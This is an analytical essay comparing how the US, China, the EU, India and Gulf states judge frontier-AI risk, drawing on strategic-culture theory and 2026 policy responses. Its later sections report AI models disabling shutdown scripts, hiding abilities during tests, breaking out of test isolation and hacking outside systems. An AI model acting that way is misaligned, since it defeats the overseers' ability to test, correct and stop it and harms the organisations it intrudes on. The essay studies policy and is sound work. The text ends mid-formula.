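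Assuming governments and companies took no new measures, the average estimates were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18% for extreme concentration of power and 12.8% for false information. These categories overlap, so the estimates can't be added together. With sensible, affordable precautions, the first two estimates fell to about 12%. Two officials could therefore estimate the same harm at 21% and 12% because one expects better safeguards.

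The definition of a catastrophe can make an even larger difference. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a stricter definition, 800 million deaths in one case, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The 21.5% figure is at least 60 times as high. The definition doesn't account for the whole gap, because different people gave the answers, and specialists tend to expect extreme outcomes more than practised forecasters do. But if two officials rely on different figures, they will be arguing partly about the meaning of "catastrophe".

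Forecasters also differ over what counts as caused by AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, those who attributed a large share of future catastrophes to AI thought it would be involved in almost everything. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate from it. The two groups could agree that a terrible pandemic was likely and still disagree about whether to call it an AI risk.

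Better definitions would not remove every disagreement. The experts in the 24-risk survey had the same written definitions but still differed sharply over the chance of catastrophe, especially from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that conflict with what people want. There is no past record for estimating how often such disasters happen. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute over loss of control to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and how people will use them. Officials in Delhi and London could accept the same definition and still disagree about all three.

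### Harm by harm

The share of the disagreement between governments that is about probability varies by harm. On cyberattacks, there is little sign that governments differ much over what the risk means or how likely it is. Indian, American and, reportedly, Chinese officials all took Mythos seriously, and disagreed mainly about who should have it. On biological weapons, the American, EU and Chinese technical documents describe much the same harm, while India's AI guidelines leave it out.

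Loss of control is a harder case because officials differ over its meaning and probably over its likelihood. The EU's Code of Practice, for example, counts even a brief loss of control, but the scientific review does not. Suppose two officials both believe there is a 60% chance of a brief loss within ten years and a 2% chance of a permanent one. If they are asked how likely loss of control is and use different definitions, one will say 60% and the other 2%, even though they agree. But specialists who share a definition also disagree widely, so some of the difference between governments is likely to be real disagreement about probability.

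Most of the disagreement in speeches and strategies is therefore about which harm officials have in mind and which they care about most. The governments probably disagree most about likelihood when the harm is loss of control, but nobody can say by how much, because none of them has published a probability estimate for a defined harm over a fixed period.

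## Is it culture, or a state's position and its government of the day?

Governments seem to differ more over which AI dangers matter most than over how likely each one is. National culture could explain this. In *How national narratives drive AI policy*, Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues (2026) compared the United States, China and the EU in pairs and argued that their policies differ partly because of "national narratives". These are collective stories, rooted in history, about who a people are and what their government should do about technology. The researchers accept that economic interests and technical disagreements also matter, but they think the stories are more fundamental because they shape what each government counts as a benefit or a harm.

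Chinese and European texts give this some support. China's main AI strategy ties the technology to "the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation", as the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out. An official who learned at school that China once fell behind and suffered for it could easily see a delay in AI as a national danger. *Achieving a ‘Good AI Society’* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2021) traced EU policy to human dignity, privacy and democracy, and to an idea of individual rights that promotes collective well-being. An official who starts from those values will look first for people whom an AI system might wrong.

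The best argument for culture is that officials can't tell from their country's interests alone what to fear. The EU and India both depend on foreign models, yet the EU wrote a binding product law and India told its regulators to avoid licences where they could. Culture should also matter more when the evidence is thin, because national narratives could shape what officials believe before they see any. A study described by BISA, the British International Studies Association, examined 81 official American, Chinese and EU documents from 2016 to mid-2023. It argues that narratives shape expectations and the way governments see their rivals, especially when a technology's future is uncertain.

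The United States, China and the EU differ in their laws, party systems and place in the AI industry as well as in culture, so almost any explanation will fit three cases. Roberts and colleagues found that EU policy was also motivated by worry that American and Chinese companies dominated whole sectors of the European economy, which is a matter of the EU's position. In 2021 they also criticised the EU for giving little thought to systemic risk. The AI Act covered it three years later. European values can hardly have changed much in that time, so the spread of generative AI is a more likely reason.

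### Can culture explain behaviour that it includes?

If a scholar decides that Americans have a competitive culture because they refused to slow AI down, the scholar can't then use that culture to explain the refusal. In his lecture *Caveat Emptor*, the Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston (2023) makes this objection to the first generation of strategic culture scholars, who counted so much as culture that no observation could have proved them wrong.

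Johnston's remedy is to define culture narrowly, as a few beliefs that officials take for granted about how common conflict is, whether one side's gain has to be the other's loss, and whether force works. Researchers can look for these beliefs in metaphors, historical analogies and repeated statements about cause and effect, and in which statements never appear. The beliefs should imply a ranking of a state's options, and researchers can then check whether that ranking predicts the state's choices better than other explanations do.

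Johnston's research shows why researchers have to check whether a state acts on the culture it professes. In texts from Ming-dynasty China, he found a Confucian tradition that preferred virtue to force and a harder one that assumed enemies had to be beaten. Officials professed the first but mostly acted on the second. Today's AI texts could mislead readers in the same way. In *US assertiveness, China’s globalism, and the emerging AI governance race*, Davutoğlu asks whether governments' calls for cooperation are sincere or rhetoric that hides a growing technological divide.

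Gray replied to Johnston in 1999 that nobody can separate culture from behaviour, because everyone who acts already has a culture. Germans "cannot help but be Germans", even when they fight in a way they would not have chosen. For Gray, culture is the context that gives an action its meaning, and need not be its cause. His best example is Britain in the First World War, which thought of itself as a sea power but sent a huge army to the continent. Culture helps to explain why Britons found the experience so alien, and why British writers of the 1920s and 1930s made exaggerated claims for their country's maritime tradition, but it doesn't explain the decision to send the army.

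Poore (2003), in *What is the context?*, pointed out a weakness in this reply. Gray allowed that geography and other pressures can stop a state from following its culture, so he was treating them as causes outside culture after all. Johnston had used the same concession against him. But Poore didn't think Johnston's programme would work either, because nobody knows how to measure a culture or say when a new one has taken over. He preferred detailed case studies that interpret behaviour without trying to isolate a cause.

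Gray and Johnston were closer than their tone suggests. In his reply, *Strategic cultures revisited* (1999), Johnston agreed that strategic cultures are critical to explaining how groups think about force and that they don't simply reflect material power. In a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2021), Gray called the argument over definitions a "burning issue for theory builders" but otherwise of no great significance.

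The difference matters here, though, because the two versions allow different tests. Johnston's version fails if a state chooses an option that its culture ranks low and that another explanation predicted. Gray's is compatible with almost any action, but it implies that a state acting against its culture will treat the episode as an exception and tend to drift back. Testing that takes decades, and governments have argued about frontier AI for only a few years. The predictions in the table therefore follow Johnston and treat culture as a lasting set of national beliefs that should show in what officials do.

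| Comparison | If national culture decides | If position decides | If the government of the day decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States before and after January 2025 | Little change | Little change, since it led in AI throughout | A clear change |
| India and the Gulf states | Different readings | Similar readings | No particular pattern |
| The American public and the president | Broad agreement | They may differ | They may differ |
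| Europe and the United States on older risks | One side stricter on most risks | The stricter side varies with what each has to lose | The stricter side changes after elections |
| Germany and France after Fukushima | The same contrast as after earlier accidents | The country that depends more on nuclear power keeps it | Policy changes where anti-nuclear parties threaten those in office |

### One country, two administrations

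The Biden administration signed the Bletchley Declaration in the autumn of 2023 and that same week issued an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. After President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, his officials moved away from the language of safety, in Vance's Paris speech and when they renamed the government's testing institute.

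Americans had the same history in 2025 as in 2023, and their companies still led the industry, so only the explanation based on the government of the day gave reason to expect a reversal. Suppose a researcher starts out thinking culture and the party in power are equally likely to be the main influence on the American reading. If such a reversal has a 10% chance of happening when culture is the main influence and a 60% chance when the party is, the researcher should now think there is about an 86% chance that the party is the main influence.

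In a similar case from the Cold War, Gray argues that Soviet foreign policy changed radically in the second half of the 1980s because Soviet ideology had changed, although American military power had not changed to match. He meant this as evidence that ideas can matter more than the balance of power. But the ideas changed within a few years, under a new leader, so the example supports an explanation based on the government of the day at least as well as one based on culture.

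Some American policies did survive the change of president. Testing for cyber and biological risks continued, as did efforts to keep advanced chips from China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says the Biden administration imposed its sweeping chip controls in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. Culture and position both predict this continuity, so the continuity doesn't help us choose between them. Transformer also relays a report that traced the key work on the controls to several people who had overlapped at a research centre and in the White House science office. A small network of officials could produce the same continuity without the influence of national culture.

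The belief that technological ties with China are dangerous is also fairly new. According to Ducci and Lee, American policy had focused on economic engagement with China since the Clinton administration. They argue that the change came from a shift in the stories that dominate American policy, and that China's rise did not make it inevitable. If they are right, the balance of power alone cannot explain American policy. But by Gray's own standard, a story that replaces another this quickly changes too easily to count as culture.

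Defenders of the cultural explanation can answer that one country may contain several cultures. Johnston found three strands of thinking in China. The first centers on pervasive conflict and fear of ideological contamination, the second on ordinary national interests, and the third on the expectation that trade and international institutions will keep conflict in check. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI governance narratives* (2026) describes two American stories about AI, one about the need to slow down and the other about the need to beat China, and finds that their policy implications conflict directly. On this view, an election brought a different American culture to power in January 2025, but the cultures themselves did not change.

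This is plausible, but the theory then loses most of its predictive power. If rival subcultures also make a reversal 60% likely, the reversal can't help a researcher decide between subcultures and party government. To do better, defenders would have to show that the subcultures are older than AI and shape how their members judge other risks. Some evidence supports this. Scholars Strategy Network, which publishes summaries of academic research, dates the Republican turn against regulation to the early 1990s and notes that Congress passed its last major environmental law in 1990. Trump's reading of AI fits this pattern of some thirty years. But the pattern belongs to a party, so a foreign diplomat trying to predict American AI policy would learn more from the next election poll than from a history of American strategy.

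### India and the Gulf states

India, Saudi Arabia and the UAE are in similar positions. None trains a leading frontier model, and all need American chips. But their political traditions are very different. India is a democracy and former colony that has long wanted to keep its distance from every great power. The two Gulf states are monarchies that have relied on American protection for decades.

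Indian and Emirati officials describe similar dangers from AI, though they should describe different ones if culture decided what they feared. A state's position predicted this agreement better than its culture did. Both groups worry that a few suppliers will control AI, both want wider access to it, and neither says much about runaway models. They also both use the word "impact" for what they want governments to concentrate on.

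The cultural explanation does better on how each country handles its dependence. India's tradition of strategic autonomy predicts that it will avoid tying itself to one supplier, and its officials do talk that way, while the Emirati company G42 moved away from its Chinese partners and accepted American security conditions. But the two countries' positions also differ, since the UAE needs American licences to get chips for its data centres, while India can bargain with its huge number of users. India is also not known to have faced the choice that G42 faced. If the United States offered India a comparable supply of chips on condition that it gave up other partners, and India refused despite serious harm to its own interests, that would be strong evidence for the cultural explanation.

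Sun and Chen (2025), in *Destined for Balance?*, tried to measure how a state's position influences the way it governs AI. They compared eight countries, including India but no Gulf state. They scored each country from 0 to 1 on how far it belonged to groups such as high-income states, then looked for combinations of memberships that went with more or less centralised governance of AI. Rich countries tended to spread control among companies and local authorities if their research was strong, and to concentrate it in the central government if their research was weak. Income and research capacity mattered more than the level of ethical risk, which Sun and Chen measured partly by the incidents that governments had reported.

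These findings predict that wealthy Gulf states with less research capacity of their own will govern AI centrally, which seems broadly right. But the study can't settle the dispute. Sun and Chen counted open models and developer communities as signs of decentralised governance, and papers, patents and AI systems as research capacity. A country with a large AI industry will score highly on both, so some of the result follows from the definitions, a problem similar to the one Johnston raised about definitions of culture. Sun and Chen also didn't measure culture, and their outcome is who governs AI rather than what officials fear.

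Antoine and Chalmers placed the Saudi and Emirati AI strategies in different groups, although the two monarchies share much of their history and have similar ambitions in AI. Neither culture nor position easily explains the difference, which may simply reflect who drafted each document and when.

### A worried public and a confident president

Most Americans don't share President Trump's confidence about AI, which suggests that it doesn't express a national outlook. In October 2026 the polling centre AP-NORC reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% thought development was too slow. A few weeks earlier Trump had blamed such worries on a "sick conspiracy".

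The poll is a limited test, since people may think AI is moving too fast because of jobs or electricity bills and never have heard of loss of control. Snyder's definition also covered only a country's strategic community, so an anxious public doesn't directly contradict it. But the American security specialists whom Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed leaned towards caution as well. Trump's reading therefore differs from the public's and from that of many people in the community whose culture he is supposed to share.

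*Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries by the polling company Ipsos, found more excitement about AI in Asia and Latin America, and more nervousness in Europe and North America. The American public's mood is close to Europe's, but American and European officials have taken very different positions since 2025. Public attitudes are therefore a poor guide to how officials read the evidence, at least in Washington. In India, the government and the public seem to agree.

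The regional pattern could reflect culture among ordinary people, but it also roughly follows income, which fits Krishnan's economic explanation of Indian optimism. Comparing rich Asian countries with poor ones would help separate the two explanations, because their incomes differ more than those of rich Asia and Europe.

### Nearly three thousand older risks

The EU's AI Act fits a familiar picture of cautious Europeans and daring Americans. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, tested that picture on risks unrelated to AI. Earlier scholars had mostly compared a few famous cases, such as genetically modified food. To get a fair sample, Hammitt and colleagues gathered every list of environmental, health and safety risks they could find, merged the duplicates, and drew 100 at random from the resulting 2,878 risks.

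For each risk, they compared the rules in every year from 1970 to 2004. A year scored +1 if Europe's rules were stricter, −1 if America's were, and 0 if the rules were equally strict or they couldn't tell. Two researchers scored all 100 risks independently, then settled their differences by discussion. They also rated their confidence in each score from 0 to 3, so that well-documented comparisons would count for more.

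The average over the whole period was +0.04 with the confidence ratings and −0.02 without them, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. The United States was stricter in the few categories with a detectable difference, such as alcohol, tobacco and other drugs.

| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
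| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Moved towards greater European strictness | 21 |
| Moved towards greater American strictness | 14 |
| Went back and forth, or followed some other pattern | 12 |

Europe became relatively stricter after about 1990, but only slightly. Between the first five years and the last five, the average with confidence ratings rose by 0.06. One risk switching from −1 to +1 raises the average by 0.02, so three such switches among the 100 risks would have produced the whole change.

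The method probably understates the differences. Hammitt and colleagues found no information on 12 of the risks and scored them as ties. They compared the rules governments announced, not how well governments enforced them, and gave trivial risks the same weight as deadly ones. Europe could therefore have been stricter on the few most important risks without much effect on the average.

The political scientist David Vogel studied a set of prominent cases and reached a different conclusion. In his account, which The Regulatory Review summarises, the United States was usually stricter from 1960 to 1990, for example on car emissions and new drugs, and Europe then overtook it. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, some of whom worked on the 2005 study, replied in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (2013) that he had chosen cases that suited a good story. Europe had become stricter on genetically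 modified food, toxic chemicals and climate change, but the United States had become stricter on mad cow disease, fine-particle pollution, smoking and terrorism. They attributed these choices to particular crises and to the people and institutions that dealt with them.

Fixed national culture is a poor explanation on either side's account. Vogel argues that Europe and America swapped places on caution within a generation, which is hard to explain by a fixed culture. Wiener and colleagues argue that Europe was not more cautious in general, and they say that both sides of the dispute reject the idea of fixed cultures of risk.

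A narrower claim could still be true, for example that Europeans are especially wary of new technologies sold by foreign companies, which would fit both genetically modified food and AI. The sample wasn't designed to test this, and it ends long before the AI Act. But a reader who infers a cautious European character from genetically modified food and the AI Act has picked two cases because they are famous, the mistake Hammitt and colleagues set out to avoid.

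### Germany and France after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. German and French officials had much the same information about the accident, and neither country's reactors had been damaged. Germany decided within months to close all its nuclear plants. French leaders treated the accident largely as a technical problem that better safety preparation could solve, and France kept most of its plants.

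Unlike the other explanations, culture would predict that the two countries also reacted differently to earlier accidents, and they did. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, French public awareness was so low "that it seemed as if the nuclear cloud had stopped at the border", according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *In Good Company. The German Energy Transition and Its Echo in France*. In Germany, Chernobyl became a dispute between the political parties. The foundation is close to the German Greens and probably favours their side, but the contrast with France was real.

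But culture can't explain everything the German government did. A few months before Fukushima, Angela Merkel's conservative coalition had pushed through a law that let reactors run for longer, as Dialogue Earth's *Power politics in Germany* (2011) recounts. The coalition later reversed itself, but a lasting German fear of nuclear power should have prevented the extension.

Party competition explains the timing better. The Greens had been in government from 1998 to 2005 and had helped pass an earlier law to phase out nuclear power. An election was due in the state of Baden-Württemberg about two weeks after the accident, and the Greens went on to lead its government. The French think tank Ifri made the point in the subtitle of its *German Nuclear*, "Green Is Good Politics", and doubted that German voters knew what closing the plants in ten years would mean. The Greens were weaker in France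 but still had some effect. Before the 2012 presidential election, the Socialists made a pact with them, and the Socialist candidate, François Hollande, promised to cut nuclear power's share of electricity from about three-quarters to half.

The third explanation is energy dependence. Nuclear plants supplied about a quarter of Germany's electricity, Ifri reported, and Germany had plenty of coal. France would have had to replace three times as large a share, with few fuels of its own. Asan Institute's *Europe's responses to Fukushima* names the lack of natural resources as a reason some European countries had chosen nuclear power. Dependence explains very well why France could not do what Germany did. It does not explain why Germany chose to give up nuclear power while Britain, which relied on it less, stayed with France in the pro-nuclear camp.

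A comparison of more countries points towards politics. *The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies* followed 12 democracies for two years after the accident and suggested, as a hypothesis for others to test, that policy is more likely to change where its opponents mobilise intensely. Arnhold notes in *The Rejection of Risk* that relations between experts and political leaders also differ between Germany and France, which may affect whose account of an accident a government accepts.

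Party competition and culture are hard to separate completely in the German case. The anti-nuclear movement was about forty years old by 2011, probably long enough to count as culture even for Gray. But it had affected policy through a party with members, seats in parliament and an election to fight. If national fears become policy this way, an AI accident should change policy most in countries where an organised opposition to AI already exists and could win votes from the government.

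## Have new findings changed official positions?

Washington, Beijing and Delhi all changed some of their policies after April 2026, and Chinese texts began to describe early signs of loss of control as already visible. These changes suggest that Mythos and the testing incidents had some effect, and that national habits don't fix officials' estimates of AI risk. Most of the first measures, though, were about defending computer networks, which every government wanted to do anyway.

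A change in a government's policy is only a rough sign that its estimate of the risk has changed. Take again a precaution that costs 10 units and halves the risk of a harm of 100 units, which is worth taking once the harm is more than 20% likely. Suppose one government puts the probability at 1% and another at 12%, and both accept a finding with a likelihood ratio of 2. The first moves to about 2% and keeps its policy, while the second moves to about 21% and acts. Both gave the finding the same weight, but an observer who looked only at policy might conclude that the first had ignored it. A government can also change its policy without changing its estimate, because a cheaper precaution has become available or an election is coming.

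Dates can rule out some explanations for a policy measure. For example, a measure from June can't be a response to accidents that companies disclosed in July. But even when a measure follows a finding and seems to be a response to it, officials may have been preparing the measure since long before the finding.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos | New finding |
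| May | Chinese regulators issue guidelines on AI agents | Agents' behaviour |
| May | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to reopen talks on AI | AI safety in general |
| 2 June | Trump signs an executive order on frontier models | Cyber defence |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in | New finding |
| 31 July | China's planning agency promises a faster AI law | Development and security |
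| 14 September | TC260 publishes version 3.0 of its framework | All risks, including loss of control |
| Late September | Trump and Xi meet in Washington | AI incidents |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord | Companies' control of their models |
| October | The EU looks into incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic | Companies' control of their models |
| 3 November | China's planning agency announces plans for safety standards | The whole life of a model |

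### Washington's order and its Accord

Trump signed his order eight weeks after the Mythos announcement. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary scheme in which developers let the government examine their most capable models. The government would have up to 30 days with a model before the company released it to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency decides which models the scheme covers, using a classified test of their "advanced cyber capabilities". The order also told agencies to set up a clearinghouse where officials, AI companies and infrastructure operators would work together to find software flaws and distribute patches. It doesn't mention biological weapons or loss of control, and it rules out mandatory licences.

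An earlier draft of the order offered the government 90 days for testing, rather than 30. The Washington Times (2026) reported that companies feared the longer period would delay their products or stop them sharing models with allied countries for testing. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks reportedly opposed the draft, while OpenAI supported the order. Because the companies' objections were about delays and sharing models with allies, the cut to 30 days doesn't show that anyone in the White House had come to think the models safer.

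Officials probably did raise their estimate of AI-assisted cyberattacks that spring, though Washington had already recognized the risk. The 2025 Action Plan had provided for testing but treated the danger as a possibility, and officials now built a new testing process and a new body for sharing patches. Mythos may not have been the only reason, since Google had recently reported that a criminal group used AI to find a flaw in its software, as Chatham House noted the day after Trump signed.

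In mid-September, Trump called fears of human extinction from AI a "hoax", according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Two weeks later, he and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his administration's name for AI). The one-page text provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Trump described the Accord as "morally binding", but Görgen (2026) objected in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that no public authority receives the auditors' reports or can punish a company that ignores them.

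On 4 October Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of an AI task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). In early December the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines. Each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to hold a board review by then. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The roadmaps will cover both biosecurity and cybersecurity, according to the Chinese finance site 中财网 (2026, *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限*).

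All this goes beyond cyber defence, because an auditor who checks a company's controls looks for accidents as well as attacks. It also brings back the word "safety", which the Commerce Department had removed from its testing centre's name in 2025. There was also new evidence to respond to. Görgen recounts that in late September OpenAI confirmed its agents had accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, earlier in the year.

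But signing the Accord required little sacrifice from Trump, so it is weak evidence of how likely he thinks a disaster is. Suppose he sees a 5% chance of a disaster that he counts as 100 units of harm. He would reject a policy that halved the risk but had a downside of 10 units, because it would prevent only 2.5 units of expected harm. With the same 5% estimate, he should sign an accord that removed a fifth of the risk if its downside was half a unit, because it would prevent 1 unit. He also had a political reason to sign something, because midterm elections were five weeks away and most of the public worried that AI was moving too fast. The day he signed, he promised not to "stifle" the technology and praised the companies for "self-policing".

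The text mentions possible future "laws or regulations". If the administration made companies hold back a model when an auditor objected, it would be accepting a real disadvantage in the race with China, and that would be much better evidence that it had changed its estimate of the risk.

### What changed in the Chinese texts

TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, released the third version of its AI safety governance framework on 14 September at the opening of the national cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The second version came out during the same annual event, so the timing was not a response to Dario Amodei's essay two days earlier, but the content does reflect the year's findings.

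In 2025, TC260 wrote that a sudden leap in AI's intelligence could not be excluded. The committee's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes a "self-accelerating" trend that AI has already shown, in which models learn and improve themselves. The committee wanted people to watch whether the technology's speed and direction would escape human prediction and control. It cited models that had disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, hidden their abilities after noticing a test, or broken out of isolation and entered real outside systems to improve their scores. The last example closely fits the Hugging Face case, so the committee was probably still revising its text in late July or August.

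The first framework put uncontrollable AI last, under ethics, while the third lists models that deceive their testers or seize resources without permission near the beginning, among the ordinary defects of AI models. The committee also wrote that AI agents might form the intention to attack a network while pursuing a legitimate task, and it wanted countries to work out common guidelines for catastrophic risks.

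This is the best evidence that any of the five governments' advisers changed their estimate of loss of control during 2026. They had moved from saying it "cannot be excluded" to citing reported cases, in a text written for Chinese developers and regulators. Their priorities stayed the same. TC260 still called innovation and development the "first priority" and still listed foreign export controls among AI risks. It also gave no probability, and its advice of "attention and vigilance" could apply to a 2% risk or a 20% risk.

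The Chinese edition contains the same warning as the English one, which Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, thought was clearly meant for Western readers. Although Beijing had just rejected Amodei's plan, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, told reporters that Amodei and the Chinese government had more in common than people assumed.

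Some of the Chinese measures can't be a response to the testing incidents. In May, two months before OpenAI's disclosure, the internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that, under the guidelines, developers must get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over what an agent decides. The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a risk. Officials had probably begun work on them before Mythos was announced, because they appeared so soon afterwards. In July Xi Jinping said AI should "always remain under human control", but the Foreign Ministry had used almost the same words in 2023.

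The planning agency's announcement of 3 November also followed similar statements made earlier in the year. Its spokesman promised on 31 July to speed up an AI law, as 钛媒体 reported in *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026), and a Foreign Ministry official told a UN meeting in August that China was speeding up its research on one. China still had no national AI law on 4 November, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

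The agency gave more detail in November. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in its technology department, said it would set safety standards for a model's whole life cycle and that developers and operators should disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, 凤凰网 reported in *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). He also promised transition periods and test zones with looser rules, to limit the burden on companies. A duty to disclose incidents goes beyond cyber defence, because it could reveal that a model had misbehaved without harming any network. By contrast, the agency's international cooperation plan of 17 July, which Yicai reproduced, devoted one of its eight points to safety, and that point focused on cyber threats and misuse.

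Wang referred directly to the year's AI safety incidents and said that no company or country could handle the problem alone. He also said that a Chinese model had helped with the response to one of the incidents, 东方财富网 reported in *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026). So he used the incidents both to argue for common rules, which Beijing had wanted since 2023, and to promote Chinese technology.

Chinese industry had its own reason to discount the American accidents. Thorbecke reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese models were advanced enough to run into such risks, and suggested that their makers might need to speed up to "feel the risks". But in August Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used a loophole to get around the limits of a test environment. The incident gave officials in Beijing less reason to treat such behaviour as an American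 fault.

### An incident channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China suspended their official talks on AI in 2024. At their summit in Beijing in May 2026, about a month after the Mythos announcement, Trump and Xi agreed to reopen them. At their second meeting, in Washington in late September, they agreed on eight points. According to 凤凰网, the two countries would establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, hold its next round in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

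Of these, only the channel adds much to what they had agreed in May. Neither side accepted any limit on its own models. The meeting did succeed by the modest standard that Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University had suggested beforehand. Sacks told the Associated Press that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, and that the two leaders only needed to "create political space" by acknowledging a danger to both countries, as ABC News reported.

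A channel is most useful when one government might mistake an accident for an attack. Suppose a Chinese model under test enters an American hospital's computers, and American officials think there is a 10% chance that it was an accident. Beijing then calls to say that it was. If Beijing would make that call after 80% of accidents but also after 40% of deliberate attacks, the call is only twice as likely after an accident, and the chance of an accident rises to just 18%. If Beijing had a record of honesty, so that officials expected such a call after only 5% of attacks, the call would be 16 times as likely after an accident, and the chance would rise to 64%. The channel's value therefore depends heavily on whether both sides first use it truthfully in small cases.

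An incident channel also depends on someone answering. Thorbecke recalls that during the spy-balloon crisis of 2023, the Pentagon tried a crisis line and Beijing declined the call. She adds that a channel for reporting incidents only helps after something has gone wrong. Still, the two governments could have limited their talks to hostile hacking, which both already feared. By agreeing to discuss AI incidents, they acknowledged that a model's behaviour might itself need explaining. That means they consider accidents plausible, though not necessarily that they consider a catastrophe likely.

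### Brussels, Delhi and the Gulf

The European Commission mostly used powers it already had. By mid-October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Its requests to the two companies go beyond cyber defence to how developers control their own models, but legislators had written the duty to assess and report such risks two years earlier. The incidents triggered that rule, so an official whose estimate had stayed at 5% throughout would have sent the same requests.

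Ursula von der Leyen had worried about extinction since at least 2023, but her promise in September to help companies "pace" the frontier was newer. The heads of several American companies had changed the situation by 2026 by asking for a slower pace, which made the idea much easier for Europe to support.

India moved further on cyberattacks than on any other AI risk. Its reported plans for an AI law and a national command centre suggest officials had raised their estimate of that risk. But CERT-In's October notice dealt with stray test agents in much the same way as thieves, and India has announced no comparable measure on loss of control.

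No Saudi or Emirati measure is clearly a response to either finding. The UAE has new cyber defences, but it would have wanted them against Iran even without Mythos.

### How officials respond to evidence in experiments

Two studies of politicians and policymakers, neither of them about AI, help explain why strong findings can have weak effects. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) ran survey experiments with 954 Danish politicians. The politicians saw user satisfaction figures for two providers of a service, such as two schools, and were asked which provider had done better. Some saw neutral labels, while others learned that one provider was public and the other private. The figures had a correct answer either way. When the labels were public and private, politicians were more likely to answer wrongly if the correct answer went against their views on private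 provision.

Politicians who received more evidence relied on their existing attitudes even more, although Baekgaard and colleagues had expected more evidence to weaken this bias. Trump's language followed a similar pattern in 2026, when he spoke of a "conspiracy" and a "hoax" after two months of disclosed accidents. But it was a proposal to slow down that provoked him, and he might have accepted reports of the same accidents from someone who proposed nothing.

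The Danish result should apply best where AI has become a partisan issue, as it has in Washington. It probably applies less to TC260, whose contributors are specialists and don't face voters. The Danish politicians also answered a survey alone, with nothing at stake, whereas a minister has advisers who can point out a misreading. The testing incidents are also more open to honest disagreement than a table of school ratings, which has a right answer.

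In *How do policymakers update their beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) asked policymakers, development practitioners and researchers, many of them at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops, to predict the effects of aid programmes. They then showed participants results from studies and asked them to predict again. Participants changed their predictions, which is evidence against any theory that estimates are fixed. But they gave too little weight to how precise the results were, and they revised their predictions more when a programme had done better than they expected than when it had done worse.

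The first of these biases could easily affect readers of AI tests. Mythos succeeded in only three of ten attempts at AISI's simulated attack, so its 30% success rate is a very imprecise estimate. If it had succeeded in 300 of 1,000 attempts, the true rate would probably have been between 27% and 33%. An official who remembers only "30%" will react the same way to both results.

The implications of the preference for good news are less clear, because governments disagree about which news is good. An official in Washington would welcome an American model with remarkable skills, but not one that ignores its limits. An official with that bias would raise estimates of what models can do faster than estimates of what might go wrong. American policy largely fit this pattern between April and September, but the evidence that models could hack was also far stronger than the evidence that people would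 lose control of them.

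## Does a state's reading decide what it contributes to safety?

A government's view of AI risk only roughly predicts what it contributes to safety. Chinese technical texts warn about losing control of AI, but Beijing has not slowed its own developers. American funding for testing models stayed the same when Joe Biden was succeeded by a president who calls fears of extinction a "hoax". What a state contributes also depends on what it must give up, how much the contribution achieves and who else is already contributing.

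The rule for taking a precaution works for contributions too, with the lost lead as a separate cost. A state that considers only its own interests should contribute when

Δp × L > c + v

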